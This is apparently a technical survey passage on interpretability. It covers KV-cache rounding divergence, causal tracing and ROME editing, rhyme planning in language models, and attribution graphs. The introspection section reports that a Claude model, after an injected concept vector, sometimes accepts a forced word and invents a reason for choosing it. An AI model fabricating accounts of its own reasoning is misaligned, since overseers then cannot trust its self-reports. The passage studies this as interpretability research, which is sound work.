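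Chodavarapu and Xu ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B with and without the cache on 700 problems from GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. They used five random seeds and three ways of choosing tokens, with replies of up to 128 tokens. The cached and uncached replies differed somewhere in all 31,500 pairs. In a smaller test, with 600 problems per model and 32 tokens per reply, switching to 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) eliminated every difference in the chosen tokens and reduced the KL divergence to about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

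Errors this small can change a word only when two candidates are almost tied. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives a related example, comparing FP16 with bfloat16, another 16-bit format. For 30 of 100 prompts, the two texts diverged at a single step where the margin between tokens was narrow. Redoing only the final matrix multiplication in FP32 made 22 of those pairs match again. That multiplication comes after the last layer and writes nothing to the cache, so rounding can also change a reply without acting through the cache.

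The 100% figure is harder to explain by rounding. In the smaller test, the FP16 runs had a flip rate of about 1%. If that means one token in a hundred and the flips are independent, about a quarter of the 128-token replies should contain no flips. If it means 1% of replies, about 99% should contain none.

Other details also suggest that something besides rounding was involved:

- Chodavarapu and Xu report that prefill leaves the two runs in identical states. The first generated token should then be identical too, but in most pairs it already differed. A user describing a similar problem in a forum post, *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, saw the scores differ only from the second token onward, as one would expect.
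- At the next step, the two Mistral runs had activations with a cosine similarity of 0.015 in the first layer, which means that they pointed in unrelated directions. The rounding error that Chodavarapu and Xu measured, 0.036%, would by itself leave the similarity at about 0.9999999.
- Cached replies were correct more often in eight of the nine conditions, for instance 6.6% against 2.0% for Mistral when it always chose the most likely token. Rounding has no obvious reason to favor correct answers.

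The runs were probably processing different tokens by the second step, which would also explain why the mean KL divergence was above 10 in the main experiment but only about 0.11 in the smaller one. It's unclear why they diverged so early. The FP32 comparison is still good evidence that rounding alone can change tokens, but probably at a rate much closer to 1% than to 100%.

### What the failed patch can show

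To find where the error is, Chodavarapu and Xu selected the 600 problems per model with the highest divergence. At the first decoding step, they copied activations from the cached run into the uncached one, first one layer at a time and then all layers together. They then measured how much of the KL divergence disappeared over up to 32 steps. The median recovery from a single layer was $-0.019\%$. Patching all layers increased the divergence by 2.6% to 5.3% on average. They concluded that the residual stream does not carry the error, so the cache must.

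The paper does not specify which positions were patched. In a cached run, a decoding step computes new activations only for the newest token, so the patch probably covered just that position. The run that received the patch had no cache. At its next step, it recomputed every key and value in every layer from the text, which erased the patch's effect unless the patch had already changed the emitted token. The patch was therefore active for one step out of 32. If all steps contributed equally to the divergence, even a perfect correction at that step would recover only about 3%.

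Copying the current token's full residual from the cached run after the last layer always reproduces that run's logits at the patched step, wherever the rounding error came from. If recovery is near zero over the whole reply, either the edit didn't last or the two runs were misaligned, and neither would show that the error was in the cache.

The patch also went in the wrong direction for testing the cache. Any stored errors that cause the divergence would be in the cached run's entries, which the experiment never changed. The null result is equally compatible with new rounding errors at every step.

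Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that they argue by elimination, and they name direct patching of the cache as the most important next experiment. A good version would keep the text fixed, replace the cached run's keys and values with those from the uncached run, and compute the next token. If stored errors cause the difference, most of the KL divergence should disappear. If it remains, the error arises while the model processes the current token.

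When patching in one vector doesn't restore a behavior, the experimenter has learned that this vector was not sufficient at that step. The rest of the cause may be in the cached entries of earlier tokens, in another layer, or in the words already written. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities only by changing the cached entries.

### Why the papers disagree

| | Qasim and colleagues | Chodavarapu and Xu |
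|---|---|---|
| Models | six, 135M to 4B parameters | three, 2B to 7B parameters |
| Arithmetic | bfloat16 | FP16, with an FP32 comparison |
| Hardware | Apple M3 Max | Nvidia H100 |
| Prompts | one simple question | 700 math problems |
| Length of reply | 30 tokens | up to 128 tokens |
| Pairs of replies that differed | 0 of 6 | 31,500 of 31,500 |

The difference more likely comes from the amount of text, since six replies of 30 tokens could easily miss a rare event. Precision doesn't account for it. The experiments that found no flips used bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits than FP16, so one would expect more flips in them.

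But Qasim and colleagues also compared KV-Direct with full caching on two Qwen models, using five prompts and 50 tokens per reply. All 500 tokens matched, whereas a 1% flip rate would produce about five mismatches on average. The KL divergence was below $10^{-5}$ but apparently not zero, so rounding differences may have occurred without changing any tokens. Easier prompts produce fewer near-ties between candidate tokens, and a different chip and software library may add numbers in a different order.

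*Knowledge Packs* reports a larger FP16 test on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 700 questions, using a cache computed in advance gave exactly the same answers as putting the same text in the prompt. This test is milder because decoding was the same and only the handling of the prompt differed, but it still counts against Chodavarapu and Xu's claim that every FP16 system with a cache gives different results from one without.

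Their findings don't contradict the proof, which assumes that the program performs the same operations in the same order. When a different routine recomputes an entry, its last digits may change, which may occasionally change a word in the output.

### A redundant copy can still be a cause

For someone trying to change a model's persona, rounding is a minor issue. It matters much more that later tokens read the stored keys and values, even if a program could have rebuilt them from something else. Qasim and colleagues express redundancy as a statement about information:

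$$I\big(K, V;\; x_{t+1} \,\big|\, h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big) = 0$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information. The equation means that someone who already knows the residual streams at all positions in some layer learns nothing more about the next token, $x_{t+1}$, by looking at the cache. The cache can still affect the next token. Similarly, if you know that a light switch is on, you learn nothing more about whether the lamp is lit by measuring the current in the wire, but cutting the wire would still turn the lamp off.

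Suppose a program has processed Nurse Reyes's system prompt and, unusually, saved the residual streams as well as the cache. If someone overwrites all the saved residual vectors with those from Priya's prompt, the reply doesn't change, because no later step reads those vectors and the keys and values already computed from them stay the same. If they overwrite the cached keys and values instead, every later token that attends to the prompt reads Priya's entries, even though the saved residual vectors still come from Nurse Reyes's prompt.

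The effect of an edit therefore depends on the software, even with the same weights and text. In Tomar and colleagues' system, editing the stored input of an old token would change that layer's keys and values from the next step on, because the program keeps recomputing them from the stored inputs. In an ordinary cached run, the same edit would do nothing, because the program reuses the keys and values it has already computed.

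Steering the newest token for a single step alters its keys and values in the layers above the edit. A cached run keeps these altered keys and values, while an uncached run discards them at the next step. Cached and uncached decoding are therefore equivalent, apart from rounding, only if nobody edits the activations.

Once someone edits the cache directly, the residual streams no longer determine its contents. The steering method in *Knowledge Packs* adds vectors to cached values, creating a cache that, according to the paper, no text could produce. Rebuilding the entries from the original text or the original residual streams would erase the edit. It would also erase any entries copied in from another model.

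Patching the residual streams of earlier tokens therefore works only if the model then recomputes the keys and values in the layers above. A fresh pass over the prompt does this automatically. If the model continues from an existing cache, the patch has no effect.

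## Causal tracing of a remembered fact

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and it learned the fact in training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this prompt to introduce causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records the residual stream at every position and layer.
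2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite the residual stream at one position $p$ after one layer $\ell$ with its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

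If $P(o)$ is the probability of the right answer, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of one restored vector are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(p, \ell) = P_{\text{restored}(p,\ell)}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

The total effect can be very large for a single fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

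Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The noise lowered the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector raised this probability most at two sites. The early site is at the last token of the subject, which is "le" in this example because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two. The effect there peaked after layer 15 (counting from zero) at 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise. In an appendix, they report a smaller rise for the same peak, from 8.5% to 15.0%. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, "downtown", in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from this token's final vector.

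They restored attention and MLP outputs separately, ten neighboring layers at a time because restoring a single output had almost no effect. At the early site, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the late site, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32.

Some prompts differ from the average. When the subject was "Mitsubishi Electric" or "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word of the name. The Space Needle prompt is also a less clear example than it seems. Benz and colleagues found "Seattle" among GPT-2 XL's top ten candidates as early as layer 3 with one wording and layer 2 with another, probably because "downtown" suggests the city. The trace peaked at layer 18 for the first wording and layer 14 for the second.

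### From the subject to the answer

The logits depend only on the last token's residual stream, so the vector restored at "le" can affect them only through attention. Restoring the vector at layer 15 changes the keys and values that the model computes for "le" in layers 16 to 47. The token "downtown" can attend to these directly. Alternatively, "is" or "in" can attend to them first and pass the information on in their own keys and values.

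If an experimenter restored the vector at "le" but held that token's keys and values in layers 16 to 47 at their corrupted values, the probability of "Seattle" would not change, no matter what the vector contained. The effect that Meng and colleagues measured therefore depends on what the restored vector contains, what the layers above do with it at the same position, and whether later tokens attend to the result. A high score identifies a vector that matters at the point where the model writes it, but not the layers in which later tokens read it.

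This also explains why the early site is in the middle of the network. The other tokens of the name stay corrupted in the restored run. Restoring "le" in the first layers does little good, because "le" has not yet taken in the rest of the name. Restoring it too late fails for a different reason. Suppose, for illustration, that later tokens read the subject only in layers 25 to 35:

| Vector restored after layer | Layers with new keys and values for "le" | Reading layers that receive them |
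|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 to 47 | 25 to 35 |
| 30 | 31 to 47 | 31 to 35 |
| 40 | 41 to 47 | none |

A restoration after layer 40 would score zero, even if the vector contained all the model's information about the Space Needle. A low score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found evidence that the vector at the last subject token keeps gaining information about the subject after the causal trace peaks. They converted this vector into scores over the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this share kept rising through the layers and reached almost 50% well after that peak. The conversion is less accurate in early layers, which may account for part of the rise.

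Restoring the residual stream at "le" after decoding has begun is too late to help. Replacing the cached entries for "le" would help only partly, because the entries for "is", "in" and "downtown" would still reflect the noisy name.

Meng and colleagues also restored the vector while freezing the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restorations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead had no such effect. So a vector from a low layer still needs processing by the middle MLPs before other tokens can use it, while one from a higher layer is already usable.

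### Blocking attention

Geva and colleagues blocked attention instead of restoring vectors to find out where later tokens read the subject. They set the attention score between the last token and the subject tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. The subject's keys and values don't change, but the last token can't receive anything from them in the blocked layers. They tested about 1,200 facts per model, blocking nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

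Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words of the prompt, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject. Part of the drop from blocking the subject occurs because the subject often includes the first token of the prompt, which these models rely on heavily whatever the prompt is. When that token was left unblocked, the largest drop was 40%.

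Geva and colleagues then blocked all but one of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived if the unblocked token was the last one in the name, and otherwise lost 50% to 100% of its probability. This supports the token position that causal tracing found, but the layers differ. For some answers, they identified an attention head whose weights link the subject to the answer. Most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45, while the causal trace for the same model peaks at layer 15.

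The heads also do more than copy the answer from the subject's vector. When the attention output ranked the right answer first, the subject's vector ranked it only about 1,000th on average. The last token's query and the head's weights select one attribute from many, so the entries for "le" need not contain "Seattle" in a form that decodes directly to that word.

Attention blocking also has a limitation, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge. If information about the Space Needle has already reached "is" in an earlier layer, it can still reach "downtown" through that token. Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out.

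### Localization versus editing

Meng and colleagues went on to use their traces to choose where to rewrite facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second weight matrix $W$ of a single MLP. Let $u$ be the activation that this matrix receives at the last token of "Space Needle", and let $m$ be an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME finds $m$ by optimization and replaces $W$ with

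$$\hat W = W + \frac{(m - Wu)\,(C^{-1}u)^\top}{(C^{-1}u)^\top u}$$

Multiplying by $u$ gives $\hat W u = m$, as intended. The matrix $C$ describes how such activations vary in ordinary text, and its inverse keeps the change small for other inputs.

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best where the traces peak, as it should if facts are stored there. They used ROME to edit 652 facts in GPT-J at nine layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation $-0.13$). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

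These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so nearly all of the variance comes from the failure at layer 28. That failure is expected from the route through the cache, because the last layer's MLP adds its output too late to change any keys or values. Scores varied little at lower layers, so tracing had little to explain there.

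The result also held when Hase and colleagues tried three editing methods besides ROME and four other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing task imitated causal tracing by using a noisy subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway.

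Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a normal run carries the information, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to store it. The cache helps explain why tracing and editing can point to different layers. An optimized vector can be as strong as necessary, and it can be inserted at any layer, as long as later tokens still attend to the subject in higher layers.

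Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change a model's output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that normally has no influence, and they link rank-one fact editing to this effect. In an example that looks similar, Benz and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that the model gave Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. "Germany" was the top candidate from layer 24, whereas the original answer, "South" for South Africa, had reached the top only at layer 42.

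*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) criticizes both halves of the original argument. It finds that many factual traces don't show the claimed division between early MLPs and late attention, and that ROME edits do much worse on tests of symmetry and synonymy than on the edited statement. One would expect the second result if the edit only adds a vector when the subject's name appears in the prompt.

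*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) applies the same doubt to attention heads. Sixteen heads that researchers had linked to truthfulness seemed to stand out under a simple steering method, but 16 random heads often worked just as well when the edits were optimized. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores anything at the edited location.

### Newer models

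The GPT-2 XL and GPT-J experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but both sites also appear in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports them in four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds them in all the language models it tested and in two vision-language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-type vision-language models, which must recognize the subject in an image, show only the late site.

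The exact layer is less stable across sets of facts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of many MLPs. In Mixtral, tracing an initial set of facts identified layer 19, but layer 21 did slightly better on new facts, so the paper interprets the result as a broad band of layers.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar MLP peak at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring the attention outputs of early layers at that token also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

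The evidence that attention stores the fact is mixed. Putting the corrupted output back in the attention layer with the most concentrated effect removed only 8% of the tracing effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. A third test, which set the outputs of five layers to zero, again pointed to attention. A simpler explanation is that early attention assembles the subject's name. The noise covers every token of the subject, so restoring a clean attention output at the last token brings back the rest of the name, which would help the model recall the fact even if the MLPs store it.

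Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, come closer to separating writing from reading. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each, with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the subject's vectors after a given layer into all the layers above, so that the subject was not processed any further. On average, the models still answered correctly when the copying started after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

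So the subject's representation is ready at an early layer, but later tokens still read from it in higher layers. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the vectors above that point with those of another subject, such as Bill Gates, the answer changed in more than 99% of cases. The layers below also matter, because with the right vectors above and Bill Gates's below, the answer was wrong for 45% of the facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Interference from the wrong name can't fully explain these errors, since copying Merkel's finished vectors into every layer still failed for 37% of the facts in Llama and 63% in Qwen. Later tokens apparently often use keys and values from several layers of the subject, including early ones.

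A second, deeper set of layers could also produce the same answer for about four facts in five. It's unclear whether the models ever use these layers this way without an intervention. But if several stages can each supply the fact, that is another reason the best layer to edit need not be the one with the highest trace.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give the most detailed account of the reading side in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Copying the vector at the last subject token from a 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt made "Real Madrid" more likely and "Juventus" less likely, with the largest effect in the middle layers.

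Niwa and colleagues then removed the contributions that individual attention heads carry from that token to the last one. Each contribution is the product $a\, W_O v$ of the attention weight, the head's output matrix and the subject's value vector. They chose the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the question. Removing these heads' contributions changed the top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with similar contributions. This identifies the heads and layers that read from the subject, which restoring the subject's vector can't do.

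Besides the route through the subject, the last token also attends to the year directly, and its MLPs turn that signal into a preference for one club. When Niwa and colleagues allowed only one route at a time, the separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect. Together the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's influence. The rest required other tokens to attend to the year. Such tokens can hold important information, like the conclusions Li found stored on punctuation. A trace that restores only the subject would miss some of the year's influence.

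### What a tracing result should state

A tracing score is hard to interpret without the position and layer of the intervention and the treatment of the keys and values that depend on it. The main experiments differ most in the last of these:

| Experiment | Intervention | The subject's keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, standard trace | restore one vector | recomputed in all higher layers |
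| Meng and colleagues, frozen MLPs | restore one vector | recomputed, but without new MLP outputs |
| Geva and colleagues | block attention to the subject | unchanged, but unavailable to the last token in some layers |
| Hochman and colleagues | copy the subject's vectors upwards | recomputed from the copied vectors |
| Niwa and colleagues, head removal | subtract what selected heads read | unchanged, but partly removed from the last token's input |

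In Meng and colleagues' main result, restoring the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15, and recomputing all keys and values that depend on it, raises the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average. If the subject's keys and values were held fixed instead, the same restoration would not change the probability at all. Summarizing the result as "layer 15 stores the fact" omits this dependence on the keys and values.

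## Plans stored on earlier tokens, and what circuit diagrams leave out

The keys and values of an earlier token can carry a plan for a word the model has yet to write, just as they can carry a fact about the Space Needle to the end of a prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a plan in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

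To test whether the model looks for a rhyme before writing this line or only at the end, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a large set of features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

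Edits at the line break changed the line that followed. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write toward "habit" instead and drop the "like a" comparison. Injecting a "green" feature from another poem could make the line end in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. One of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include closely related words.

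Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have had no plan, or the transcoder may have had no feature for it.

### From the line break to the last word

They also made the same edit at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green", and measured the probability of a different last word. Only the edit at the line break had an effect, even though later tokens were much closer to the rhyme.

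The words of the second line stayed the same in this test, so the edit could affect the prediction of the last word only through the line break's keys and values. According to the circuit diagram for this prediction, the "rabbit" features at the line break activate "say rabbit" features at the token before the rhyme, and these raise the logit of "rabbit". Later edits may have failed because the heads that retrieve the plan attend mainly to the line break, so a "green" feature on the word "starving" would have little effect on what they retrieve.

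When the model writes the whole line afresh, an edit at the line break can also affect the line by a second route. The line break is the last token of the prompt, so the model predicts the first word of the new line from the residual stream at that token. The edit can change that word, and the rest of the line may follow from it. The 70% figure doesn't separate the effects of the two routes.

### The same question in open models

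Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, but several groups have looked for similar plans in models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one.

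They gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, and suppressing its features for the planned word made the right article less likely. This is planning by their definition, but it doesn't require the model to store the plan. The "accountant" features are active at "is", the token from which the model predicts "an", and the model can work out "accountant" again at the next step. In couplets, where a plan has to last for a whole line, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones did little to shape the line toward it.

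Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?*. They built steering vectors from first lines in two rhyme families, such as rhymes with "sick" and rhymes with "pain", and added each vector at a single token. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

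To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the model chose a word from that family about as often. They conclude that there is backward planning in all 23 models, including the Qwen3 family. Their criterion is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's, because the line only has to favor a rhyme family, not a specific word. Words that rhyme can also share a topic, as "night", "light" and "bright" do, so some of the effect may have little to do with rhyme.

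In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used activation patching to compare the two positions. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", patched a single token, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word. The prompts they list already contain the first few words of the second line, so the patch can't work by changing the word right after the line break. The table shows the results of patching all layers at once, which replaces the token's keys and values in every layer above the first.

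| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Linear probes could predict the rhyme from the line break in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information.

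Single-layer patches in Gemma-3-27B show that information about the rhyme moves from the last word of a line to the line break after it. Around layer 30, patching the last word stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, through which the line break attends to the last word. Transferring only what these heads pick up from the changed word produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for the best single-layer patch. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

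These heads write the rhyme to the line break. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues steered the line break in layer 27 and identified two heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read the rhyme from the line break. Both attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line. Replacing only these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. The researchers tested this on four couplets, at tokens chosen because steering had a large effect there.

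*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adapted the Haiku experiment to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. When the prompt contained the second line up to the rhyme, edits worked only at or next to the final token, the reverse of the result in Haiku. When Gemma 2 2B wrote the whole line after an edit at the line break, the injected word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme didn't follow it. The edit acted only through the second route, changing the next word without leaving a usable plan.

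Jacopin had to choose features by the words they promote, so the experiment could have missed a plan stored in some other form. A patching test on Gemma 2 2B avoids that problem. Replacing the line break's activations in every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The activations differed between the poems, so the line break held some information about the last word, but the rhyme didn't depend on it. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalizes, not a refutation.

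Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since a plan at the line break matters in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama-3.1-70B. In most open models, later tokens seem to attend to the last word of the first line. They may retrieve only the sound to match, and the model may select the actual word late.

Rhyme could also be an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked in small models for similar groups of features related to code types and cooking, and found none. The models may still plan in those areas by other means.

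### A word put in the model's mouth

Claude models also use activations at earlier tokens when they answer questions about their own replies. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed them a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with a random word such as "bread". In the next message, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

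Lindsey then ran the same conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the residual stream at the tokens of the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. The test used 50 random sentence-word pairs, and another Claude model judged the answers.

Three controls narrow down the cause:

- A vector for an unrelated word served as a comparison, to make sure that the effect depended on a match with the forced word.
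- Adding the "bread" vector at the follow-up question, after the forced word, had no similar effect.
- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the vector had not simply overwritten the text.

The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the layers. A layer about two thirds of the way up, which worked best in two of Lindsey's other introspection tests, had no effect here. Of the nine production models in the study, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest change, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

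Both versions of the conversation contain the same words up to the model's answer, so the difference in its answer must come from altered keys and values, either at the sentence's tokens or at later tokens that attended to them. The injection is retroactive only relative to the forced word, because the model processes everything after the sentence with the edit in place.

Lindsey describes two ways a model could answer the question, either by working out from the text what it would have said or by using the intention it had computed earlier. The experiment rules out an answer based on the words alone, but explanations between these two remain possible. For example, the vector may make the model represent the sentence as partly about bread, which would make "bread" a plausible association even if the model stored no intention. The copying control doesn't exclude this, because a model can copy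 a sentence correctly and still misrepresent its topic.

A cache patch could help show whether the model's answer depends on something stored at later tokens or on attending to the altered sentence again. After the model has processed the forced word, an experimenter could restore the original keys and values at the sentence's tokens. If the model still accepted the word, its answer would depend on what was stored at the later tokens.

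Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied the related ability of large open models to notice that someone has injected a concept. The models could detect an injection but could not reliably identify the concept, and often guessed common words such as "apple". A general signal that something is wrong does not explain the "bread" result well, because that result depends on a match between the vector and the forced word.

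### What attribution graphs hold fixed

The diagram that connects "rabbit" at the line break with "rabbit" at the end of the couplet is an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To make these effects add up exactly, the method freezes the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt.

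This leaves out part of what an edit does. Suppose a head gives the line break a weight of $a$ and receives the value $v$ from it. If an edit changes both, the contribution changes by

$$\Delta(av) = a\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta a + \Delta a\,\Delta v$$

An attribution graph contains only the first term. If $v$ falls from 5 to 4 while the weight stays at 0.8, the contribution falls from 4 to 3.2. But if the edit also makes the line break less relevant to the query and the weight drops to 0.2, the contribution falls to 0.8. The weights on all the other tokens then rise, since attention weights sum to 1.

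Attribution graphs therefore show what attention carried between tokens, but not why heads attended where they did, which is the main question for some prompts. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction. This shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found it. In Lindsey and colleagues' example of a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", a crucial step appears to work by changing where heads attend, so the graph misses it. The couplet's graph also doesn't explain why the token before the rhyme attends to the line break.

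Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill it. Queries and keys are linear functions of the normalized residual stream. If each such stream is roughly a sum of features with directions $u_m$ and strengths $f_m$, the attention score splits into pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_n + \text{remainder}$$

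Each term pairs a feature at the current token with one at the earlier token. The remainder covers biases and whatever the features don't capture. Rotary position encoding would add a rotation between the two matrices. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, which identifies the heads whose scores need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attention scores came partly from features for names in general and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles. In a test of this, reducing the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", only where they enter the keys of the relevant heads, made Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for an aunt instead. The values were unchanged, so the name was still available, but the model no longer retrieved it.

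Queries can be just as important. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, but it answered no when Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of heads that compare the color with the fruit.

The "Sally" experiment required edits to roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits, probably because those heads could no longer compensate. Their method explains an attention score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The couplet is not among their case studies, so why its last words attend to the line break is still an open question. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026)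 use other decompositions to look for the causes of attention.

### Naming the writer and the reader

An older study of a much smaller model covers both what attention carries and why it goes there. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2-small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, and its main steps are:

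1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and write this to the residual stream.
2. At the final "to", another group, the S-inhibition heads, attends to the second "John" and brings that information over.
3. The information changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy the name to the output.

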